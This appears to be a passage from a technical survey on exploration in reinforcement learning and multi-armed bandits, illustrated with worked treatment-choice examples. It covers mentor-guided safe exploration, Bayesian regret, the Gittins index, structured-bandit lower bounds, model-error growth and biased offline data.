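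Kosoy discounts later rewards, and the effective horizon is roughly the number of future steps that matter. If the effective horizon is a million steps, regret is of order 32,000 and the agent delegates about 32 times, ignoring constants and the number of hypotheses. But the worst-case regret bound grows at least as fast as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, the bound is uninformative until the effective horizon is around a trillion steps.

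Maillard and colleagues' agent needs very little help, but someone still has to carry out the policy it is trying to learn about, perhaps in a simulator. Plaut and colleagues add that the agent's regret and the number of observed steps can grow in proportion to T in the worst case, because both depend on how bad an irreversible action can be.

Mentee makes the weakest assumptions about the environment and has the weakest guarantee. It is a Bayesian agent that defers to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's policy by deferring. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn and eventually almost stops deferring. Mentee was the agent that did better on the grid with traps. It deferred on about 7% of steps and also earned more than its mentor, who avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random.

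Deferring to the mentor makes exploration as safe as the mentor's own actions, but Mentee may still enter a trap when it acts on its own if it generalizes badly from what it has seen. Cohen and colleagues also considered a mentor who only vetoes dangerous actions, which would interfere less. They prefer deferring, since a mentor may not recognize a complicated sequence of actions as dangerous but may still avoid it because it is unfamiliar.

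### Where the mentor's knowledge comes from

One objection is that a mentor only shifts the harm from exploration to someone else. The surgeon who supervises a beginner knows which cuts are fatal partly because earlier surgeons made them. The lower bounds still apply to whoever gathered the evidence first, just as 100 hospitals that share results need as much exploration in total as one hospital alone. But those trials are already done, and any number of new agents can use the results. Kosoy argues that prior knowledge is not such a strong assumption, because people already have it for every task that a person can accomplish. However, this knowledge is difficult to pass on, since much of it is intuitive and hard to write down.

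A group can also learn from mistakes that no individual could survive. Someone who eats a poisonous mushroom may die, but those who watched learn not to eat that kind. A trap for one person can be a recoverable loss for the group, as long as the disaster doesn't reach everyone who could learn from it.

The objection is stronger for actions that nobody has taken. Suppose an untested drug would cure 90% of patients, but no mentor has ever prescribed it. The agent of Plaut and colleagues takes an action by itself only if the mentor has chosen it in a similar situation, so it will never prescribe the drug. Its regret can still be low, because it is compared with a mentor who doesn't prescribe the drug either. Kosoy compares the agent with the best possible policy, but her guarantee requires an advisor who sometimes takes the best action, and no advisor in this example does. Mentee might try the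 drug, but its guarantee doesn't ensure that the attempt is safe.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. This avoids the danger but gives up whatever the new action could have achieved.

Some warnings come from the agent's own experience. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious but nonfatal food poisoning. They note that their model doesn't cover this kind of learning. Cohen and colleagues compare it to childhood, when parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that she might break an arm but not her neck. By the time she is on her own, she should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Both examples assume that small accidents provide information about large ones. An agent can't learn this way about an action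 that gives no warning before it causes a catastrophe.

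## Whether an agent with the correct prior still pays to explore

The regret bounds for bandits and MDPs mostly concern agents that have to do well in every environment in a model class. But a doctor who has seen many new treatments tested knows which cure rates are possible and also roughly how often a new treatment is better than the standard one. A prior expresses this knowledge as a probability for each environment, and it is correct if environments occur with those probabilities.

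Bayesian regret is regret averaged over environments drawn from the prior. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward given the prior, accounting for what the agent will learn along the way, so no other policy has lower Bayesian regret. But it can still lose reward by exploring, in two senses. It may give up immediate reward for information. *Asymptotically efficient rules in multiarmed bandit problems* (Anantharam and Varaiya, 1988) discusses this tradeoff between experiments and immediate gains. The policy may also earn less than an agent that knew the environment from the start.

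### Three patients or four

Suppose treatment A is known to cure 60% of patients. Treatment B is new, and the doctor considers every cure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. B's expected cure rate is then 50%. It rises to 67% if B cures its first patient and falls to 33% if it doesn't.

The doctor can find the best policy by backward induction. She works out what to do for the last patient after every possible set of results, then for the second-to-last patient, and so on back to the first. The table gives the expected number of cures.

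| Patients left | A for everyone | B for the next patient, then the best choices | If she knew B's cure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.133 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.783 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.433 | 2.72 |

With three patients left, she should give them all A, but with four left, she should try B on the first. If it works, the best choices for the other three patients give 2.067 expected cures. If it fails, she goes back to A and expects 1.8 cures among those three. The expected total for all four is ½ × (1 + 2.067) + ½ × 1.8 = 2.433.

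Trying B loses 0.1 expected cures on the first patient and gains 0.133 on the others. The doctor still expects 0.287 fewer cures than if she knew B's cure rate. With three patients, she sacrifices no expected cures to gain information, but her Bayesian regret is 0.24. No policy can avoid these losses without more information.

The Bayes-optimal policy is best only on average over the prior. If B cures 90% of patients, a doctor who always prescribes B does better than the policy, and if B cures 20%, a doctor who never tries it does better.

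This calculation becomes large when both treatments are unknown. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (Kaufmann, 2016) describes the problem as an MDP whose states are the agent's possible beliefs. For two treatments, a state consists of four numbers, the counts of cures and failures for each. Jacko (2019) computed the optimal first choice for up to 4,440 patients on an ordinary computer in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, far more than many researchers had thought possible. Each additional treatment adds two numbers to the state, so this approach soon becomes impractical.

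### The Gittins index

The solution is much simpler if the problem never ends and each step's reward counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. Gittins and Jones proved in 1974 that the agent can then act optimally by giving each arm a number and always pulling the arm with the highest one. This number, now called the Gittins index, depends only on the discount rate and on what the agent believes about that arm.

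An arm's Gittins index is the guaranteed reward per step that would make the agent indifferent between taking that reward forever and trying the arm first, with the option of switching to the guaranteed reward later. *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* (Banks and Sundaram, 1994) defines it through a stopping problem of this kind, which involves one arm at a time.

For a treatment with a known cure rate, the index is that rate. If future cures count 10% less with each patient, an untested treatment with a uniform prior has an index of about 0.70, although its expected cure rate is only 0.50. The index is higher because the treatment may turn out to be good, and the doctor can drop it if it isn't. After one cure the index is 0.80, and after one failure it is 0.50. The doctor therefore tries the untested treatment, B, before A, whose index is 0.60, but switches to A if the first patient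 isn't cured.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, use a different problem to show why looking one step ahead is not enough. Someone has an open box containing 10 and may pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes. One contains 14 with probability 1/2, the other contains 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. She can keep the contents of only one box. If she could open just one more, she should choose the box that might contain 14, which gives an expected total of 11 rather than 10.6. But since she can open both, she should start with the box that might contain 18, which gives an expected total of 11.4 rather than 11.3. The index of a closed box is the smallest amount she would need to have already for opening it to bring no expected gain. It is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, so starting with the higher index gives the right order.

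In one proof that the index policy is optimal, the agent pays a fee for every pull. Each arm's fee starts at its Gittins index, the highest fee at which the agent can expect to break even on that arm if it quits at the best time. Whenever the index falls below the fee, the fee drops to the new index, and it never rises. No policy can make a profit on average under these rules, so every policy's expected reward is at most the total fees it expects to pay.

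Each arm's fees can only fall, and they don't depend on when the agent pulls the arm. Because later payments count less, the agent pays the highest discounted total if it always pulls the arm with the highest current fee. This policy also breaks even, since it never leaves an arm whose index is above its fee. It therefore earns as much as any policy could.

The argument requires the arms to be independent and to change only when played. It also fails if switching arms carries a penalty. Banks and Sundaram proved that no index is then optimal in general, because the value of leaving an arm depends on whether the agent may want to return to it, which depends on the other arms.

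The argument also fails when the number of steps is fixed. Suppose the doctor has only two patients. Treatment C cures either everyone or no one, with equal probability. Treatment D cures everyone with probability 2/7 and half of all patients otherwise. If these are her only options, she should start with C, for 1.32 expected cures compared with 1.29 for D. Suppose she can also use a treatment known to cure 67% of patients. Now she should start with D, for 1.346 expected cures, compared with 1.340 if she starts with the known treatment and 1.335 if she starts with C. The new option reverses the order of C and D, which can't happen if each treatment's index depends only on that treatment.

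In practice the error is often tiny. Kaufmann simulated a version of the index that accounts for the remaining time, on two arms for up to 70 steps, and its Bayesian regret was very close to the optimum. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) likewise found this policy almost indistinguishable from the optimal one for two arms and short horizons.

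### Average regret over a long run

The next question is how the lowest possible Bayesian regret grows with the number of steps. Lai (1987), in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, answered it for smooth priors, which spread their probability over a continuous range of mean rewards. Even the Bayes-optimal policy has Bayesian regret of order (ln T)². In Kaufmann's version of the theorem, the constant for two treatments with independent uniform priors works out to 1/6:

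Bayesian regret ≈ (1/6) · (ln T)²

For a million patients, this is about 32 cures.

The squared logarithm is consistent with the Lai–Robbins bound, which grows only as ln T, because that bound holds the environment fixed and its constant becomes very large when the gap is small. Bubeck's argument gives a regret of order ln(TΔ²)/Δ for a gap Δ. Under a smooth prior, a gap between 0.01 and 0.1 is about ten times as likely as one between 0.001 and 0.01, but the smaller gaps cause roughly ten times as much regret. Each tenfold range of gaps therefore adds an amount of order ln T to the average, down to gaps of about 1/√T, below which the two arms are so similar that choosing the wrong one hardly matters. The number of such ranges is also proportional to ln T, so the average regret is of order (ln T)².

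Integrating over all the gaps, with noise properly accounted for, gives the same constant of 1/6. In this calculation, gaps below 0.1 occur in only 19% of worlds but account for about 44% of the regret over a million steps.

Lai also showed that simple rules based on optimistic estimates achieve the best rate both in a fixed environment and on average over the prior. These rules don't use the detailed shape of the prior. Over a long enough run, a smooth prior therefore gives the agent no advantage in the leading term, because the data soon outweigh it, though the prior can still help a lot early on. Lai's lower bound, like that of Lai and Robbins, describes only long-run growth, and *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (2023) notes that no logarithmic lower bound on Bayesian regret exists for a finite number of steps.

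### What the prior has to say

Some priors leave the agent with much more regret. In *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Bubeck and Liu (2013) proved that Thompson sampling has Bayesian regret of at most 14√(KT) under any prior for K arms with rewards between 0 and 1. They also showed that under some priors every strategy has Bayesian regret of at least √(KT)/20. In the hard bandit used to prove the worst-case lower bound, for example, even an agent that knows everything except which arm is best can't reliably find that arm in time.

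Other knowledge can keep regret below a constant, however long the run. Bubeck and Liu showed this for Thompson sampling when the agent knows the best arm's mean reward and a minimum gap between it and the other arms. Suppose the doctor knows that one of two treatments cures 60% of patients and the other at most 50%. She can judge either treatment by its own results, and if one keeps curing 60%, she has no reason to try the other again.

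Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, measured how much a prior helps by how uncertain it leaves the agent about which action is best. This uncertainty is the entropy

H(A*) = −Σₐ P(a is best) · ln P(a is best)

The entropy of the agent's prior over which arm is best is ln K if all K arms are equally likely to be best, and zero if the agent already knows the best arm. In either case, the agent may not know any arm's actual reward rate.

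Russo and Van Roy then defined the information ratio of a step:

Γ = (expected regret)² / (expected reduction in H(A*))

If Γ is small, the agent has high regret only on steps where it expects to learn a lot about the best action. Suppose Γ never exceeds some limit G. The expected regret of each step is then at most √(G × information gained). The information from all steps together can't exceed H(A*), since the agent can't remove more uncertainty than it started with. The total regret is highest if the information arrives evenly over the T steps, which gives

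Bayesian regret ≤ √(G · H(A*) · T)

For Thompson sampling with K arms and rewards between 0 and 1, the information ratio is at most K/2. With ten treatments, a million patients and each treatment equally likely to be the best, the upper bound on expected regret is about 3,400 cures. If the doctor is 99% sure which treatment is best and the other nine share the remaining 1% equally, the bound falls to about 620. At 99.99%, it is about 80.

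The Bayes-optimal policy can't do worse on average than Thompson sampling, so the same upper bound applies to it. This bound can be far too high. For two treatments with uniform priors and a million patients, it is about 830 lost cures, compared with 32 from Lai's formula. Its advantage is that it holds for every prior and every number of steps. Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bound that depends on the prior.

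The information ratio also accounts for what one action reveals about others. In a linear bandit with d features, K/2 becomes d/2, however many actions there are. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) interprets the ratio as roughly the regret incurred per bit of information about the best action, and notes that a similar bound holds for any algorithm, using that algorithm's own average ratio. When there are very many similar actions, the entropy of the best action overstates how much the agent needs to learn. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) shows that learning a "blurry" version of the truth is enough for low regret. For example, a doctor choosing a dose doesn't have to identify the exact best one.

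### Settling on the wrong arm forever

A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't always learn which arm is best, even with unlimited time. Suppose again that treatment A cures 60% of patients, treatment B's cure rate has a uniform prior, and each patient's cure counts 10% less than the previous patient's. Prescribing A forever yields 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 expected discounted cures. Trying B once, then keeping it forever if it works and otherwise returning to A, yields 6.2, so the doctor should try B.

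If the first patient isn't cured, the doctor should never prescribe B again. Treating one more patient with B would be worth only 5.93, even if it revealed B's exact cure rate. B is better than A in 40% of worlds, and in a fifth of those the first patient isn't cured, so in at least 8% of all worlds she prescribes the worse treatment from then on. Stopping is still the right decision, because testing B further would lower her expected total.

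Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild found it in 1974 for a seller choosing among a few prices without knowing how demand depends on them. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) studied it in a more general model with discounting, in which the Gittins index gives the optimal strategy. According to *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms* (2012), Banks and Sundaram proved that whenever an optimal discounting agent selects an arm, there is a positive probability that it will keep selecting that arm forever.

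The problem is rarer when the doctor is more patient. If future cures count only 1% less with each patient, the doctor gives up on B after at most three failures in a row. The chance that B is better and still fails three times in a row at the start is about 0.6%. Without discounting, a longer run makes information about B more valuable, because more patients can benefit from it. The consistency condition of Lai and Robbins is stricter and rules out any strategy with a fixed chance of settling on the wrong arm. Jacko describes this as giving complete learning priority over the reward earned along the way.

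Agents that ignore the value of information get stuck more easily. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who always charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. In one example, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give 50% at a price of $1, so the seller can't learn which one is right from whether a customer buys at that price.

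If she gives the second formula a probability of 2/3, a price of $1 maximizes her expected revenue. She charges it forever and earns 50 cents per customer. The best price would bring in 54 cents if the first formula is true and 53 cents if the second is. Harrison and colleagues proved that two modified versions of this policy keep the seller's total expected loss below a constant, however many customers arrive. McLennan had shown in 1984 that even an optimal seller who discounts the future can end up charging the uninformative price.

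### When no deliberate exploration is needed

A greedy agent always takes the action that looks best so far. This is enough if the agent's ordinary choices already produce the data it needs.

One such case is a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees some features of each situation before it acts. Suppose the effects of two treatments depend on a patient's age, weight and blood pressure. A greedy doctor gives each patient the treatment that seems better for them. If the patients who get each treatment differ enough from one another, the doctor can learn from their results how its effect depends on all three features, even for patients who are currently getting the other treatment.

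Bastani and Bayati (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that greedy choices achieve the best possible rate of regret when there are two arms and the contexts are sufficiently diverse. Kannan and colleagues studied a related case in which the diversity comes from small random variations. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) extends this work by showing that the greedy algorithm almost matches the best Bayesian regret rate of any algorithm on the same problem.

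The patients who get each treatment have to be varied, and variety among patients overall may not be enough. Goldenshluger and Zeevi's *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information* gives an example with two types of patient, which we can call young and old. The numbers below are average health gains in two possible worlds.

| | Treatment 1, young | Treatment 2, young | Treatment 1, old | Treatment 2, old |
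|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| World 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In world 1, the doctor should give treatment 1 to the young and treatment 2 to the old, and in world 2 she should do the opposite. But if she follows the best policy for world 1, she sees average gains of 0 and 1 in both worlds. World 2 is therefore a confusing alternative, and she can rule it out only by sometimes giving patients the treatment that looks worse. Goldenshluger and Zeevi proved that the number of such choices must grow as ln T in the worst case, as in an ordinary bandit.

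An agent may not know in advance whether its contexts are diverse enough. Bastani and Bayati therefore proposed Greedy-First, which starts greedily and uses the observed contexts and rewards to decide whether it needs to explore. In their simulations, Greedy-First explored less than Thompson sampling and standard optimistic algorithms and performed better.

Greedy choices can also be enough if all the randomness is outside the agent's control. A shop that orders stock each morning doesn't know how many customers will come, but its order doesn't affect their number. Once it has seen the day's demand, it can calculate the profit from every order it could have placed. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies problems of this kind, called exogenous MDPs. The agent knows how its actions change the part of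 the state it controls and what rewards follow. It doesn't know the process that generates outside events such as demand or prices, but it observes these events whatever it does.

In the simplest case, the agent chooses the action that would have earned the most on average in the past. Over n rounds with A actions, its regret is of order √(n ln A), compared with √(nA) in the worst case for a bandit. For a shop with 1,000 possible orders and rewards between 0 and 1, regret over 1,000 days is guaranteed to be at most about 83. A bandit guarantee of order √(nA) would be about 1,000, which is the maximum possible regret.

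For problems with several steps, Liang and colleagues analyzed an agent that estimates the outside process from its data and plans as if the estimate were correct. With H steps per episode, its regret over n episodes is at most of order H² · X · √n, up to logarithmic factors, where X is the number of possible outside conditions. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions or on the size of the part of the state that the agent controls. In simulated storage problems, this greedy planning consistently did better than planning with optimistic estimates.

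Like the investor who can look up how every stock did, this agent loses some reward while it has little data, but it never has to choose an action that looks worse in order to learn.

The agent must know both the rewards and the transitions. Liang and colleagues proved that if either is unknown, then for every purely greedy algorithm there is an MDP in which its regret is proportional to the number of episodes. The agent must also observe the outside events completely. A shop that records only its sales can't tell how many customers came after the shelves were empty, so to find out, it may have to order more than it expects to sell.

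## When the agent already has a nearly correct model of the world

An agent sometimes knows enough to rule out most possible worlds before it starts. It still has to explore if a confusing alternative remains, meaning a world that looks the same as the true one while the agent follows the true world's best policy, but in which another policy is better.

### Two problems with two possible worlds

Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 50%, and the doctor knows the two rates but not which treatment has which. The only other world in her model class has the rates swapped, so every patient on A also gives her evidence about B. She can prescribe whichever treatment looks better so far. By a normal approximation, about 50 patients in total get the worse treatment and she loses about 5 cures, whether she treats ten thousand patients or a billion. For a doctor who knows neither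 rate, the Lai–Robbins formula gives 68 lost cures for a million patients and 102 for a billion.

Now suppose she knows that A cures 50% of patients and that B cures either 40% or 60%. If B cures 60%, she will learn from B's own results that it is better than A, and her regret can again stay below a constant. If B cures 40%, she should prescribe A, but she learns nothing about B from A's results. Each patient on B provides evidence of kl(0.4, 0.6) = 0.081 on average, so a consistent strategy must give B to at least about 12.3 × ln T patients. If T is one million, that is about 170 patients and 17 lost cures.

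Lattimore and Munos (2014), in *Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits*, illustrate the second problem with a company that decides each week whether to buy a new kind of advertising. The company knows its returns without the advertising, but it learns nothing about the returns with it by not buying. They prove that regret can stay bounded if a good enough estimate of the best arm's mean is sufficient to identify that arm as best. Their algorithm keeps every world that fits the data and chooses the arm that is best in the most favorable of them. Once the estimate is precise enough, all the remaining worlds have the same best arm.

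The company can't avoid the regret by testing less. Suppose rewards have normal noise with variance 1, and advertising is either 0.1 better or 0.1 worse than not advertising. Lattimore and Munos's bound implies that a strategy that keeps its regret to 10 over a million steps when advertising is worse must have a regret of at least about 900 when advertising is better.

### The Graves–Lai bound

In 1997, Graves and Lai gave a general formula for how much testing the remaining alternatives require. Let the agent pull each arm a about η(a) · ln T times, and choose the numbers η(a) to

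minimize Σₐ η(a) · Δₐ

subject to Σₐ η(a) · KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ) ≥ 1 for every confusing alternative ν′

As before, νₐ and ν′ₐ are arm a's reward distributions in the real world and in the alternative. Each condition requires enough evidence to give odds of about T to 1 against one alternative. If C is the lowest possible value of the sum, every consistent strategy has regret of at least about C · ln T over a long run. *Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits* (Combes, Magureanu and Proutiere, 2017) proved this for very general kinds of structure and gave an algorithm, OSSB, that reaches the bound. OSSB repeatedly estimates the arms' means, solves the problem above as if the estimates were correct, and tests whichever arm is furthest behind the number of tests that solution requires.

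If the arms are unrelated, the formula reduces to the Lai–Robbins bound. If no confusing alternative exists, C is zero. *Structure Adaptive Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits* (2020) calls the bound an "insurmountable limit", but the bound, like the Lai–Robbins formula, describes only long runs.

Knowing the shape of the problem can rule out most of the alternatives. Suppose the doctor chooses among ten doses and knows that the cure rate rises to a single peak and then falls. A distant dose can't be best unless the doses between it and the current best are also better than she thinks. Combes and colleagues show that she therefore needs to test repeatedly only the two doses next to the best one. If the cure rates are 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the formula gives a regret of about 135 cures over a million patients, compared with 294 if the doses are unrelated.

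Knowing even a single number about the arms can lower the regret bound. *Sparse Stochastic Bandits* (Kwon, Perchet and Vernade, 2017) studies an agent that knows how many arms have a mean reward above zero. The paper mentions data from a search engine in which only about 50 of 1,500 results are relevant to a typical query. Suppose that one result has a mean reward of 1, 49 have 0.5 and the rest have 0, with normal noise of variance 1/4. The bound is 774 × ln T for an agent without this knowledge and 49 × ln T for one that knows there are exactly 50 good arms. For the second agent, a seemingly worthless arm could be the best one only if one of the 50 apparently good arms were worthless, so evidence for the good arms is also evidence against all the others.

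The best test may also be an action that could never be the best choice. Suppose the doctor who knows that A cures 50% of patients and that B cures either 40% or 60% also has a treatment C, which cures nobody if B is weak and 45% of patients if B is strong. If B is weak and she has a million patients to treat, she can rule out the possibility that B is strong by giving C to about 23 of them, which loses 11.6 cures. Testing B instead would lose 17. But optimistic strategies and Thompson sampling never prescribe C, because it isn't the best treatment in either case. Combes and colleagues cite a proof that neither approach can achieve the lowest regret in all structured bandits.

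### The best mean and the gap

Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, asked which facts an agent must know for its regret to stay bounded. For two arms with known means in unknown order, they gave a simple strategy. The agent compares each arm's average reward with the midpoint between the two means. If the arm with the higher average is above the midpoint, the agent pulls it. Otherwise it pulls both arms once. When the noise has variance of at most 1, regret never exceeds

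Δ + 16/Δ

where Δ is the gap. After rescaling for rewards of 0 or 1, this guarantees the doctor a loss of at most 40 cures when the rates are 60% and 50%. Bubeck and colleagues also proved that regret of order 1/Δ is unavoidable even for an agent that sees the results of both arms at every step. What remains is the loss from noise, and having to explore adds at most a constant factor.

If the agent knows only the gap, regret still grows logarithmically. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and B cures 50%, but the doctor knows only that the rates differ by ten percentage points. She can't rule out from A's results alone that B cures 70%. Bubeck and colleagues considered such a pair of possible worlds, with a gap of Δ and normal noise of variance 1 on the uncertain arm. They proved that over T rounds every strategy has a regret of at least ln(TΔ²/2)/(4Δ) in at least one of the two worlds.

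Knowing only the best mean is more useful. If the doctor knows that the better treatment cures 60%, she can rule out a world in which B cures 70%. Bubeck and colleagues at first claimed that regret of order ln(T)/Δ was still unavoidable for some gaps, but Lattimore and Munos found a strategy that contradicted this. Garivier and colleagues later gave a strategy whose regret is at most 36 · ln(17/Δ)/Δ + 3Δ for each worse arm, no matter how long the run is. The constant is large, though. For a gap of 0.1 and noise of variance 1, the guarantee is about 1,850, which the Lai–Robbins formula doesn't reach until T is about 10⁴⁰.

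These results assume that the known numbers are exactly right, though the midpoint strategy tolerates small errors. If the doctor believes the rates are 60% and 50% but they are really 58% and 48%, her midpoint of 55% still separates them. But if they are really 54% and 44%, six points lower than she believes, both averages eventually fall below 55% and she alternates between the treatments forever. She then loses 50,000 cures per million patients, far more than if she had started with no belief about the rates.

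### Small errors over many steps

In longer tasks, an agent may plan with a model of how its actions change the world. Suppose that at each step the model assigns at most a share ε of the probability to the wrong next state, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. After t steps, a share of up to tε of the model's forecast may be wrong. Over H steps, the predicted total reward can therefore be wrong by up to

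ε + 2ε + … + (H − 1)ε ≈ εH²/2

This is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh. Errors in the predicted rewards add up only in proportion to H. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same two rates for models that predict a compressed description of the state.

The quadratic formula overstates the possible error in long tasks, since a forecast can't be more than 100% wrong. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) derived a tighter bound for long tasks by tracking the share of the forecast that is still right, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. Their bound is exact when the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1 but its model predicts, at each step, a chance ε of moving to a state with no reward. The table uses ε = 0.1%.

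| Steps H | Error by the quadratic formula | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 9,000 |

A model that is 99.9% right at every step therefore causes little error over 10 steps but can be almost useless over 10,000. An agent that follows the best policy for its model can lose up to twice the error in the table, because the model may undervalue the truly best policy by that much and overvalue the chosen one by as much again.

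When states are positions or images, small differences may also grow by themselves. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a standard bound on the resulting error. If the model multiplies any difference between two states by at most L per step, a one-step error of ε becomes at most ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)) after K steps. Over 50 steps, the bound is 50ε when L is 1, but more than 1,100ε when L is 1.1. When L is 0.9, the error never exceeds 10ε.

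One remedy is to plan only a few steps ahead. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time because of the quadratic growth. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes other remedies, such as returning to real observations at intervals and using several models to judge how uncertain a forecast is. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses 100 models where an earlier method used five, because a small group represents the uncertainty poorly in long simulations. These methods make long plans more reliable, but an agent still needs real-world data to find errors that all its models share.

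### Features that are almost right

An agent may also know which features determine the reward but not their weights, as in a linear bandit. If the linear formula is only approximately right, the agent may have to try every action.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that an agent may need exponentially many episodes even if a linear formula predicts the values of every policy to within an error of order √(H/d), where H is the number of steps in the task and d is the number of features in the formula. This holds for deterministic tasks in which the agent knows what every action leads to and lacks only the rewards. It also holds if a linear formula approximates the transitions and rewards instead of the values.

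A simplified example uses the almost perpendicular vectors from the leaking complete graph. Suppose that 50 yes-or-no choices lead to about 10¹⁵ possible endings, of which only one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. With 10,000 features, each ending can have its own vector, whose inner product with any other ending's vector is between −1/6 and 1/6. If the weights equal the vector of the rewarding ending, the formula predicts 1 for that ending and between −1/6 and 1/6 for the others, so its error is never more than 1/6. But the agent can't compute these weights without knowing the rewarding ending, and it learns almost nothing about the other endings from a reward of 0 at one of them. It therefore needs about 5 × 10¹⁴ episodes on average to find the reward. If the values in such a deterministic task were exactly linear in the features, Wen and Van Roy's algorithm would make at most 10,000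 suboptimal choices.

*Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) replies that an agent can find the rewarding action efficiently if the linear formula is accurate enough for every action. In the example, the features allow accurate predictions but don't indicate which action is rewarding. With a maximum error of 0.005 instead of 1/6, at most about 13,000 such feature vectors fit into 10,000 dimensions, so the agent could try every action. The accuracy the agent needs therefore depends on the number of features.

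Below that threshold, a small error can cause a larger loss at every step. Suppose one of two million actions has a success rate of 59% and the rest have a rate of 50%. With 10,000 features, a linear formula can predict every rate to within one percentage point. Even without noise, an agent with a million steps has only a 50% chance of trying the best action, and it loses about seven percentage points per step on average. The largest loss that a given error can cause grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. Du and colleagues report that Van Roy and Dong, and Lattimore and Szepesvári, extended their lower bound to bandits of this kind and showed that its dependence on the error and the number of features is tight.

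Du and colleagues trace the difficulty to the choice of data. The agent could fit the weights with a few examples from the right part of the task, but it doesn't know in advance which part that is. They prove that the search can remain exponential even if the agent knows that a linear rule identifies the best action in every state by a clear margin.

### Old records and simulators

A doctor rarely starts without any data. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 50%, and she has records of patients who received B at another hospital. If B works equally well at both hospitals, each record gives her as much information as treating a new patient with B. Evidence from independent sources adds up, so the inequality of Garivier and colleagues applies to the records too. For a million patients, the Lai–Robbins formula requires 677 patients on B, and 677 records provide the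 same evidence.

If the other hospital prescribed only A, its records would leave her just as uncertain about B, no matter how many there were.

B may also work slightly differently at the other hospital. If its cure rates at the two hospitals could differ by five points, B might cure 60% of patients here and 55% there. Each record then provides only a quarter as much evidence, because the comparison is between 50% and 55% instead of 50% and 60%. The table applies the same calculation to other differences.

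| Largest possible difference between the hospitals | Records of B needed to replace all testing |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 677 |
| 2 points | 1,065 |
| 5 points | 2,750 |
| 9 points | 69,000 |
| 10 points or more | No number is enough |

If the possible difference between the hospitals is as large as the gap between the treatments, B could still be the better treatment here, even given the same records. More records would make the estimate for the other hospital more precise but wouldn't help the doctor choose. A simulator that may be biased has the same limitation, however many times the agent runs it.

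Biased data can also be worse than none. Suppose the doctor has 10,000 records of A from a hospital where it cured only 45% of patients, and she treats them as her own. She then prefers B, which cures 50% of patients here, even though A cures 60%. If she follows KL-UCB, she won't try A again until she has treated more than 10²¹ patients. Over a million patients, she loses about 100,000 cures. For a doctor with no records, the formula gives a loss of about 68.

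A related problem arises in longer tasks when the model is trained on data from a different policy than the one being evaluated. A second version of the simulation lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* measures the model's error only on the kind of data used to train it. The error in a policy's predicted value then has an additional term that grows with the difference between that policy and the one that collected the data. For example, a simulator trained on cautious driving may predict cautious driving well but be wrong about other kinds of driving.

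The same condition appears when an agent chooses among a huge number of tools. Majumdar (2026), in *Greedy Is Enough*, proves that if only k of M actions affect the reward, a simple procedure can find them using a number of samples that grows with k and ln M, not with M. But the data must already include enough trials of each useful action. An agent that doesn't know which actions those are may have to try most of them to collect such data.

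An agent with a perfect simulator may still have to search. A simulator that can start in any state makes some exponentially hard problems easy, but the agent in Du and colleagues' problem already has one and still doesn't know the rewards. If every trial in the simulator is accurate and harmless and uses few resources, the agent can search there without losing any real reward, though the search still takes computing time.

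### What a language model already covers

A language model trained on millions of proofs starts a new one with a great deal of knowledge. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) separates two ways this knowledge might help. It could reduce the number of answers that someone has to grade, or the number that the model has to generate.

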